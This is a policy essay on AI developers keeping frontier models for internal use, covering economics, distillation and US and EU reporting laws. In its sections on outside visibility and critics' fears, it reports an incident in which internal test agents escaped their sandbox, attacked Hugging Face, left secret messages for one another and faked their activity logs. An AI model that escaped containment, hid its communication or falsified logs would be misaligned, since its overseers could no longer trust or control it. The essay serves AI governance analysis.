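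L is the hardest quantity to estimate. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, when Anthropic overtook it, and almost 50% in the third, after OpenAI released new models and cut prices aggressively. If many of the customers behind that growth had left and come back, low switching costs would make r high but L fairly small. The revenue figures can't confirm this, because they don't separate returning customers from new ones.

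### How quickly open models catch up

Even if no other company sells an equally good model, an open-weight model will probably match a private one eventually, and then anyone can use the capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed ones on Epoch AI's index of general capability. This lag corresponds to an h of 25%.

In July, Britain's AISI published a comparison of models' hacking abilities, based on separate security tasks and simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed at levels closed models had reached four to seven months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months.

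AISI cautioned that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match the larger jumps that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The same month, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to release it with open weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. AISI and Epoch AI use different measures, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since July, but it hasn't closed.

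The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune models to tests they have seen. Traders and drug researchers mostly face unfamiliar problems, so the longer lag may better indicate how long an advantage from a private model would last.

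All these lags are measured from the closed model's release. A developer can use a model privately before then, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so its advantage over open models lasts somewhat longer. But other closed developers are usually closer behind than open ones, and the advantage ends when the first of them catches up.

The open-weight lag also limits how old a model the developer can sell. If the developer kept each new model private for four months, the one it sold would be, on average, no better than what customers could download. Customers who wanted the best model would go to a competitor, and those who wanted a cheap one could run an open model. A developer that wants customers for its second-best model can therefore keep only a slightly better one private.

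### Distillation

Releasing a model exposes it to distillation, one of several ways rivals can match it. Commey adds the rates at which rivals succeed by each route. Suppose rivals would need an average of 12 months to match a model through their own research and six months through distillation. With both routes open, the average is about four months. Withholding the model closes the distillation route, so the lead could last 12 months instead.

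In that example the developer gains eight months by hiding its outputs, but nobody knows how large the real effect is. Big Technology credits talent, specialisation, open-source collaboration and fierce competition with bringing models such as Kimi K3 close to the US frontier. If these matter more than distillation, keeping a model private would extend its developer's lead by much less. A developer can also make distillation harder without withholding anything, as Anthropic tries to do with Fable's classifiers.

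How much a private model reveals to rivals depends on how it is used. A coding assistant shows customers the code it writes and often an explanation, and rivals can train on both. A trading desk reveals little more than its orders, so its model is harder to distill than one sold as a product. In either case, the model itself can still be stolen.

### Selling products instead of models

In July 2026, Big Technology made a case for keeping the best models private. It expects five to seven developers at the frontier instead of one or two, because of Chinese open-weight models and spending by Google, Meta and SpaceX, which it regards as less concerned with profit. It argues that this competition lowers the price anyone can charge per token, so most of the profit goes to companies that make the best products and to those that own the computing power to run them. A developer with a narrow lead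 may therefore do better by keeping its best model private and using it to build its own products.

Prices have fallen, which is consistent with this argument. Anthropic charged 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 in November than for Fable 5 in June, and OpenAI's price cuts helped its revenue recover. But OpenAI's recovery shows that lower prices don't have to reduce revenue, because customers can buy more tokens.

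The timing model does not account for product customers who keep paying after a rival catches up. Trading profits stop at that point, but a customer who adopts an accounting program may keep paying for years. A three-month lead could therefore be worth a lot if the developer used it to win customers who stay. However, a long-established software company will also have loyal customers, and three months is not long to win them over.

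If a developer withheld its best model, software companies would probably be among the first customers to leave. They build products on the model and compete with each other, so a company that stayed with an older model would fall behind a competitor that bought a better one elsewhere. Software companies' share of Anthropic's sales is unclear, since usage-based revenue may include what people pay to use Anthropic's own products.

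When Altman rejected the idea of keeping the best models private, he also said, "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." That statement, made in an interview, does not bind OpenAI, and it is easy to make while sales are the company's main source of income. According to Landymore, OpenAI's president says that most of its revenue now comes from businesses, which would be especially likely to object if they lost access. Altman's statement will be tested when OpenAI can earn more by using a model privately than by selling it.

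### Would developers replace their customers?

The more of a shop's profit a shopping-centre owner already gets in rent, the less reason the owner has to take over the shop. Suppose a clothes shop makes $120,000 a year before rent and pays $100,000 in rent. An owner who is 80% as good at selling clothes would make $96,000 by running it, less than the rent. If the shop made $1 million before rent and still paid $100,000, the owner would make $800,000 by running it, eight times the rent.

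Like a landlord considering whether to replace a tenant, an AI developer gains by replacing a customer only if its skill, as a fraction of the customer's, exceeds the share of the customer's profit it already collects. The comparison is weak for trading, where token fees can be a tiny share of the profit, and stronger for translation, where competition between agencies leaves little profit for the developer to take over.

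Customers often know things that a developer doesn't. In June 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater published results from six document-analysis tasks that its investors considered trivial. The best frontier models scored around 50% on their own and less than 80% with instructions from Bridgewater's experts. Bridgewater then trained a Chinese open-weight model on examples its experts had labelled, and that model scored 84.7% at about one-fourteenth of the running cost. Six tasks at one firm are a narrow test, but a developer that wanted to replace Bridgewater would also have to acquire its experts' knowledge.

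Developers are nevertheless moving into their customers' markets. Anthropic sells the coding assistant Claude Code and a design product, and OpenAI has built its coding agent into ChatGPT. In February 2026, shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell information to lawyers and other professionals, fell after Anthropic launched legal and financial tools. The falls reflect investors' fears and are not evidence that either company lost customers. Ehsan reports that in the year to September, the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 grew from about 950 to more than 11,900. Competition from Anthropic therefore hasn't stopped businesses from buying its models.

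Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant relied on Claude, is the best-known case of a developer cutting off a customer. Anthropic cut off its access in mid-2025, while Windsurf was in talks to sell itself to OpenAI. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also promoting Claude Code to the same programmers, so the decision could also have helped its own product.

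But Anthropic kept selling Claude to other coding tools that competed with its own, so the case is better evidence that a developer will refuse to supply a direct rival than that it will cut off customers to replace them. The case also gives customers a reason to buy from several developers, which makes it easier to leave one that starts withholding its best models.

Competition law prevents only some refusals of this kind. In the United States, a company can usually choose its customers. Courts have made an exception when a monopolist ended a profitable arrangement to harm a competitor, but they apply it narrowly. European Union law can require a dominant company to supply something its competitors can't do without. The maker of a coding tool that can switch to another developer's model would struggle to win a case under either rule.

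A developer with a long lead and no close rival would have the most to gain from withholding its models, but it would also face more legal risk. Several developers that agreed to keep their models private would face much more legal risk than if each decided separately, because competition law is far stricter about agreements between competitors.

### Why rivals can push either way

More competition raises h, which shortens the lead, but it can also make withholding cheaper. Suppose a price war cuts both r and L in the earlier example by 60%, to $40 million a month and $240 million. With a three-month lead and no set-up delay, the developer now gains $517 million by withholding, whereas before it lost $17 million. If private use takes three months to set up, the developer still loses $105 million.

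Each month of secrecy can also be worth more in a close race, so v can rise as the lead narrows. Suppose two companies are looking for the same drug and one is a month ahead. If the leader shares its model, the other may reach the patent first and leave it with nothing. With a two-year lead, it could share the model and still expect to win. The same applies to AI research when a small delay decides who has the best model on the market.

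A developer also gains less from withholding a model when rivals are close behind. If it expects a rival to release an equally good model next month, withholding would gain it only one more month of private use. It might do better to release first and win customers while it has the best model for sale.

A narrow lead suits private uses that benefit the developer immediately, such as AI research, or leave it with something lasting, such as a patent.

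## What outsiders can see of an unreleased model, and what the law requires

When a developer uses a model privately, for AI research or to win a patent, outsiders can't test it and may not know it exists. They learn about it mostly from what the developer chooses to publish and what the law requires it to report.

### What a release reveals

A general release produces evidence that the developer doesn't control. Users report faults, researchers run their own tests, journalists investigate, and rivals look for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of this evidence, so regulators know only what the company tells them.

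In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, which California law had made binding (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders could make this claim, whether or not it was right, because the launch gave them something to compare with those commitments.

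Rare faults also take a lot of use to find. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 100,000, and the public runs 10 million sessions a day, users will encounter the fault about 100 times a day. Ten partners that each run 100 sessions a day would encounter it once every 100 days, on average. A large developer's staff may use a model heavily enough to find the fault quickly, but they usually have to keep the company's secrets.

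| Source of evidence | General release | Ten partners | Internal deployment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone can publish a complaint | Partners, if their contracts allow it | Staff who speak out |
| Independent tests | Any customer can run them | Testers whom the developer admits | Testers whom the developer admits |
| Press | Reporters can try the model | Announcements, partners and leaks | Announcements and leaks |
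| Rivals | Can buy access and test it | Only those that are partners | None |
| Victims of accidents | Can complain publicly | Can complain if they trace the cause | Can complain if they trace the cause |

Outsiders can learn something about an unreleased model from the results its developer publishes. Anyone with the right skills can check a mathematical proof without using the model that found it. But a developer has no reason to publish a price forecast it is still trading on.

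An accident can also expose a private model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on two models that OpenAI was testing internally. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they escaped the test environment and reached the open internet. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If the agents had done similar damage on OpenAI's own servers, no outside victim would have been there to notice.

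### What critics fear

In January 2025 most developers' safety policies centred on testing models before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this is too late. Testing before sale makes sense for a car or a toy, because the main risk is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can endanger other people while it is still inside the company, because someone can steal it, employees can misuse it, or it may pursue goals nobody intended. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use and to be open about how they manage unreleased models. It conceded that secrecy helps security somewhat, because thieves are less likely to target a model they haven't heard of.

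Three months later Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published a longer paper, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). It argued that developers might come to use their best models only in-house. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that could replace them might make the company more money if used internally than if sold. Withholding it would also slow competitors down.

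The evidence for such a trend was thin, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged. One Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 but didn't show it to the public until early 2024. These are both cases of delay, and a better example of the strategy is Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that says its only product will be a safe superintelligence. This implies that it will keep every earlier model private.

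Stix and colleagues were most worried about faulty models with wide permissions. Safeguards often make a model less useful, and a company has less reason to accept this when no customer will see the model's output. A model that helps build its successor may also need access to the company's code and computing power, and permission to run the code it writes. If such a model secretly pursued its own goals, it would be well placed to interfere with the systems meant to control it.

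In 2025 this was speculation, because there was no public evidence of what internal models could do on company systems. The OpenAI incident has since provided some. According to Mission Local, an independent investigation by METR found that a "swarm" of agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. These incidents show that a developer can't always rely on its own logs, though they don't show that models in everyday internal use behave this way.

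Concentration of power is harder to assess. Stix and colleagues feared that a company with automated researchers could pull so far ahead that it gained economic and political power before anyone else noticed, and could then disrupt democratic institutions. Anthropic is now a listed company, so outsiders would see large trading profits in its accounts, although the accounts need not show which model earned them. A growing lead in AI research would be much easier to miss because it brings in no revenue at first.

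Governments may also base policy on weaker models than the ones developers are using. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview, but outsiders testing Claude's ability to build exploits had to use Opus 4.6, which did far worse in Anthropic's Firefox test. A legislator who relied on tests of released models that month would have badly underestimated the danger. METR made a similar point about image generators, that people who don't know a model can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene won't think to distrust such pictures.

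### California's Senate Bill 53

Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. Rules now exist, but they are uneven. The table covers models that only the developer's own staff use.

| Rules | In force from | What the developer must do | Who receives reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Send risk summaries every three months; report serious incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | None |
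| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register; send the same summaries; report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | None |
| Illinois AISMA | January 2027 (audits from 2028) | Send the same summaries; report incidents within 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency; incidents also go to the attorney general | Yearly audit |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025 | Probably keep a safety framework and report serious incidents | The European Union's AI Office | The regulator can request documents |
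| US executive order | June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | Federal agencies | Voluntary access before release |

California's law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines "deploy" as giving someone outside the company access to a model to use, change, copy or build into other software. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments in the report and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require this report for a model used only inside the company.

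A large developer must also explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. A late amendment replaced public disclosure of these assessments with confidential summaries (California Legislature, 2025), and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request.

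A quarterly reporting schedule can miss a model's early use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its announcement. If a developer reports every 13 weeks and starts using a model at a random point in the cycle, the chance that no report falls due in the first six weeks of use is 7/13, or 54%.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a crime such as a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

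The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. Deception counts if a model uses it to defeat the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in was an attack on computer systems, so the duty to report it probably depended on the clause about deception. The agents had faked logs, but they did so during a test in which OpenAI had told them to hack. It is arguable whether that test was designed to provoke deception. Constantin, citing Politico, reports that the incident triggered no duty under California law, but LawAI, a legal research group, calls the answer "far from clear" under the California, New York and Illinois laws.

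OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for behaviour that could break through another company's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not a model that damaged only its developer's own systems. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed better information about serious incidents among California's needs.

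Ziosi says the law trusts companies to manage risks while giving government the power to verify their claims. For internal use, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. Kwon and Casper note that the state receives summaries without the underlying test results and cannot independently check them. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. By mid-September, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed further bills on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

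Employees could fill some of the gap. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, as Kwon and Casper point out. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who happens to find a problem while doing other work may have no protection under this law.

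### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed both the ban on developers releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and the requirement for a yearly outside audit. The amended law follows California's on most points, including the quarterly summaries of internal risk.

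The amended law is stricter than California's in a few respects. Large developers must file a statement with the regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The regulator also has more power than California's agency to write further rules. But registration only identifies companies and doesn't reveal which models they run. The amendments also removed the law's protections for employees who report safety concerns.

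The original law also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the amended version doesn't mention distillation. A developer could distil a large private model into a small, fast one for trading, and if training the small model took fewer than 10^26 operations, it might fall outside the law.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. From 2028, auditors will see unredacted documents and judge whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. The developer will have to publish a redacted copy of the auditors' report. An auditor could therefore discover that a company had skipped a promised review of an internal model. But the audit is about compliance,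 so the report may contain little about what the model can do.

Illinois also gives developers less freedom over timing. The law firm Clark Hill notes that a developer can replace the quarterly schedule only if the state agency accepts the alternative.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act may cover a purely internal model, depending on how its provisions are read together. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, which seems to exclude a private one. But the Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. According to one of its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the rules, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into such a system.

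Staff usually connect a model to tools and company data, which makes it part of a system, so Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal deployment within the EU would be covered. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt, but in their view the exemption should not extend to a model that speeds up commercial product development. These readings were untested when they wrote in January 2026. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes a separate memo that argues for including internal deployment and discusses exceptions and objections.

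Developers that sign the Act's Code of Practice must assess serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. They must give the regulator a detailed report on the model's abilities and test results only when they place it on the market. For an internal model, Kwon and Casper expect the regulator to get mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. This is hard to reconcile with the recital, because if building a model into an internal system puts it on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

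The Code handles changes to a model more flexibly than the US state laws. A developer must update its assessment after changes such as giving the model new tools or having it use much more computing power to answer. However, the developer judges whether a change is large enough to require an update, and many small changes can add up to a large one.

### Federal control of releases

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Cooley reports that in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. As of July, however, WSGR Data Advisor reported no known federal challenge to California's or New York's law. Illinois' law may be more exposed to a challenge because it requires audits.

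The federal government has nonetheless begun to control releases. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave several departments and security agencies a larger role in managing AI risks, mainly through voluntary cooperation. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

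The public has learned little from these arrangements. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The 30 days are counted back from a release, so the scheme doesn't obviously cover a model that its developer never plans to release.

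The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model parameters. Kwon and Casper argue that officials can't demand material about a model they don't know exists, and that internal use gives them no reason to look for one. The bill's ban on deploying noncompliant models would apply only once a model left the developer's custody.

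### How the gaps affect a trading model and a shared model

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps common to these laws. The laws often leave unclear whether they cover internal use. Assessments happen at fixed points, although internal models keep changing. Regulators also lack the information they need to find out what companies are running.

A large Californian developer that uses a frontier model only to trade does not have to publish a transparency report. It does have to describe in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither California nor New York defines the phrase. It is unclear whether the phrase covers use by a desk of 20 traders, who might be less than 1% of the staff and still earn a large share of the profit.

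Trading profits aren't a catastrophic risk, so a developer could cover weapons and hacking in its quarterly summary without mentioning the trading desk. A specialised model might fall outside SB 53 altogether, since the law covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on market prices probably meets neither condition.

The developer might retrain its trading model every night, so a January assessment would describe a different model from the one in use by March. This matters less for trading than for AI research, because a better price forecast doesn't make a model more dangerous in the law's sense. The lack of information matters more, because market regulators can examine the developer's orders but can't tell from them what model produced them. A trader who thought the model was manipulating prices would probably not count as a protected employee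 under SB 53.

Suppose the developer shares the model with ten hedge funds. Ten outside users are enough to count as deployment in California, so the developer must publish the same kind of report as it would for ten million. The main uncertainty is whether an exception applies for third-party access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could describe an early partnership as an evaluation, though this would become less convincing once the funds were trading with the model every day.

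The public would learn from the report that the model exists, what it is for and what general restrictions apply. The developer would not have to name the ten funds, disclose what they pay or reveal a promise to give no one else access. It could also redact trade secrets if it described the kind of information it removed and why. So the public would learn much more about the model's dangers than about who was profiting from it. That fits SB 53's purpose of preventing catastrophes, but it leaves the economic side of withholding a model almost unregulated.

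A sole user and a developer with one partner are therefore in very different legal positions, even if the edge is almost as scarce with a partner as without one. A developer that wants to avoid publicity has a reason to run its own trading desk instead of taking on a more skilled partner.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

Some developers now review models before their own staff use them, as METR had urged. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work in August after its upcoming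 Astra model reached a critical risk threshold. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

These reviews could catch problems that a test before release would find too late. But OpenAI writes its own safety cases and decides whether they are good enough, so outsiders have to trust its judgment.

Stix and colleagues proposed that developers write a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, before internal deployment and share it with selected staff and government agencies. Developers normally publish system cards at release, and California accepts one as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Restricted access counts as deployment, so a model like Mythos Preview needs a transparency report even though the public can't use it. The state laws don't require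 a system card for a model with no outside users.

Outside investigators can add evidence that a company's own report lacks. METR has done this at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic's heavy redactions show that a company can still limit what the public learns.

Companies also tend to volunteer facts that help them or would come out anyway. Anthropic has announced mathematical results from models it hadn't released, which is good publicity. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, which Politico says it had no legal duty to do. However, Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion, and OpenAI might not have been able to hide its role for long. A developer whose private model worked well and harmed nobody would have neither of these reasons to disclose it.

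Companies can also withdraw promises. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, has warned that many of them are quietly walking back their safety commitments. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which turns some promises into legal duties. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

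### Could rules on release push models inside?

If the law burdens the release of models but not their internal use, some developers will release fewer of them. Kwon and Casper warn that the most capable models may then be kept for internal use, where oversight is weakest.

The earlier example shows how large this effect might be. In it, a developer would withhold a model to protect a trading edge only if the weaker public version still earned more than 97% of the $10 billion that the full model would earn from its other uses. Suppose a new rule adds $500 million to the cost of releasing the full model but doesn't apply to the weaker version. The gain from withholding rises from $295 million to $795 million, and the threshold falls to about 92%. If both versions have to comply, the cost is the same either way and the threshold stays at 97%.

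Today's state laws probably cost developers far less than that, since the major ones were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required it, as California's legislature noted. Federal intervention can cost more. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026, so if the two models it had to withdraw would have added 10% to sales, the 19 days without them cost it about $240 million. Still, both Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models in November, which suggests that the controls have delayed releases but not stopped them.

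While the government spends up to 30 days examining an unreleased model, the developer's staff can keep using it. If they use it for AI research, the developer may extend its lead. Anthropic's 14-day wait would remove part of that advantage, but it is voluntary.

Kwon and Casper propose applying the safety and security requirements for released models to comparable internal ones. Developers would then save nothing on compliance by keeping a model private. It is hard to decide, however, when internal testing becomes internal use. A regulator could ask whether the company relies on the model's work, but it would have to trust the company's answer. It could instead set a threshold for the total computing power used to run the model, which is easier to measure. That threshold would cover a harmless model that thousands of employees use for email and might miss a dangerous one that a small team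 runs for a week.

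## Reporting rules for capabilities that disclosure would devalue

Treating private models like released ones would give regulators more information, but some of that information is commercially valuable only while competitors don't have it. A company that announces that its model can predict share prices tells every competitor that this is possible and worth paying for. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to resist disclosing what regulators need to know, even when a model is safe.

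The cost of an announcement depends on what it contains:

- That a capability exists. Rivals learn where to look, though not how to get there.
- How strong it is. Rivals learn how much to spend on catching up, and other traders learn how wary to be.
- How it works. Rivals can copy it.

A regulator judging whether a model is dangerous needs to know that it exists and roughly what it can do, but seldom how the developer trained it. A developer can usually report how strong a model is at trading or AI research without revealing the method. With software flaws, existence, capability and method are much harder to separate, because a report that a particular file contains a serious flaw gives a skilled searcher most of what they need to find it.

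### Public summaries and private reports

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions for developers to answer about the models they use in-house. The table gives some of these questions, with the risks of answering them and the proposed remedies.

| Category | Sample questions | Risk of answering | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
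| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones? What share of internal computing do they use? | Rivals hear of new models early, or speed up their own research in response | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay; give computing figures only in summary or in private |
| Usage | Which tasks do the models do? Do they run for minutes or days without a person steering? | Rivals learn how the company works; critics object to how little people supervise | Describe uses broadly in public and give details to trusted outsiders |
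| Safety measures | How does the company monitor the models? Has it tried to fool its own monitors? | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to evade the safeguards | Redact the public version and send the full one securely |
| Governance | Who has access? Which uses does the company forbid? | Weak practices embarrass the company, so it may avoid looking for them | Let outsiders review the practices in confidence |

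Each developer would publish a short report and send a fuller one to regulators or independent evaluators. It would update both reports every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer separate reports to a new section in each system card, because developers publish system cards only when they release a model, and a card may leave out internal work unrelated to that model.

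They would start with four questions that they think would place little burden on developers. Three are about safeguards: which worrying behaviours the company watches for, what protections it has, and how much of the code and data pipeline for training frontier models gets human expert review. The fourth is about how, in broad terms, internal models' abilities differ from those of public models "in relevant domains".

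That last question is the most likely to expose a capability whose value depends on scarcity. Charnock and colleagues think it is reasonable to ask, partly because Anthropic's and OpenAI's own safety policies may already require the information. They also note that Anthropic described Mythos Preview's leap in hacking skill before any general release. That announcement brought Anthropic publicity, but a developer with a trading edge would lose money by answering the question, and could decide that finance isn't a relevant domain.

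A model used only for trading might fall outside the proposal, which covers models that do "privileged tasks". These are tasks that shape the developer's own AI research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or testing other models. The definition usefully includes public models that staff also use for research. It would also include a general-purpose model that both trades and helps to build its successor.

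### Investment holdings: disclosure after a delay

US investment managers have reported their holdings for decades, although doing so can reveal what they know. Congress created the requirement in 1975 to increase confidence in the markets. It applies to any manager with discretion over at least $100 million of certain securities, mainly shares traded on US exchanges. The manager lists its positions at the end of each quarter on Form 13F and has 45 days to file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it.

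A position bought on the first day of a quarter can therefore stay out of these filings for about four and a half months. One that a manager buys and sells within the quarter never appears. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), managers also leave out short positions, and they don't have to explain why they hold anything.

A manager that needs longer, for example because it is still building up a position, can ask for confidential treatment. It files the sensitive holdings privately and notes on its public form that it has left some out. The initial request can cover three, six, nine or 12 months, and the manager can apply for more. If the SEC refuses or the period runs out, the manager has six business days to publish the holdings.

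The SEC receives hundreds of these requests a year, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Division of Investment Management Offers Guidance for Form 13F* (2019). In a letter to managers, SEC staff wrote that each request must fit a narrowly defined category, include full supporting evidence and show that secrecy is in the public interest.

Hidden holdings seem to contain valuable information. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide*, studied filings from 1999 to 2007. Over the following 12 months, hedge funds' hidden positions beat their disclosed ones by 5.2% to 7.5%. Hedge funds made up about 30% of the institutions but 56% of the confidential filings, and they took almost three times as long to build the hidden positions.

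In the same study, when the SEC refused a request and the holdings came out within 180 days, the share prices rose by about 1% on average. A fund with $500 million of those shares still to buy would have paid roughly $5 million more. Prices barely moved when holdings were revealed after a similar delay without a refusal, presumably because the funds had finished buying.

A manager could gain time even from a confidentiality request that failed, because the holdings stayed hidden while the SEC considered it. The SEC usually took two to 12 months to refuse a request. In August 2007 the hedge fund manager D.E. Shaw filed a blank form, arguing that imitators were copying its strategies. The SEC refused in October, and the firm then revealed 3,991 positions worth $79 billion, 11 weeks after the normal deadline. However, Agarwal and colleagues found that funds with more past refusals were more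 likely to be refused again, which gives managers some reason not to abuse the process.

Partial disclosure can also mislead. In August 1997, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway left its well-known 8% stake in Wells Fargo off its public form because it had reported the stake confidentially. Wells Fargo's shares fell 5.8% in an hour. The SEC tightened its guidance the next year, and since 2023 the form has had a checkbox to make omissions clearer.

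### Software flaws: a decision for each secret

The US government handles the zero-days it finds or buys differently, deciding case by case whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying, law enforcement or military use. It does this under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), created in 2010.

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the procedure. An agency that finds a flaw sends a description and a recommendation to the VEP's secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other agencies. Those agencies then have five days to explain how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. If the agencies can't agree, they vote. An agency that has to disclose a flaw must do so within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year, or within one business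 day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are using the flaw.

The board includes both the National Security Agency (NSA), which exploits flaws, and the Department of Homeland Security, which defends against them. Its 2017 charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, which announced the charter, listed four interests to weigh: defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with foreign partners. It argued that disclosing every flaw would amount to unilateral disarmament.

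The government has said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews, but outsiders can't check this. ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, reported 39 disclosures for the 2023 fiscal year in its one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Ten of these were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The appendix omits the number of flaws kept secret, which would be at most four if the 90% figure held that year. It also lists the number patched as "unknown" because the agencies don't collect that information.

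Zero Day describes other failures of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which the US government uses to decide whether to disclose software flaws. From 2010 to 2013 agencies largely ignored the process, and only the NSA reviewed the flaws it held, in its own way. Sellers can keep a flaw out of the review by requiring a non-disclosure agreement. In 2017 the White House promised to publish annual figures, and Congress later required them for every year from 2018, but by early 2025 only the 2023 figures were available. Most of the VEP is policy, not law, so a new administration can change it.

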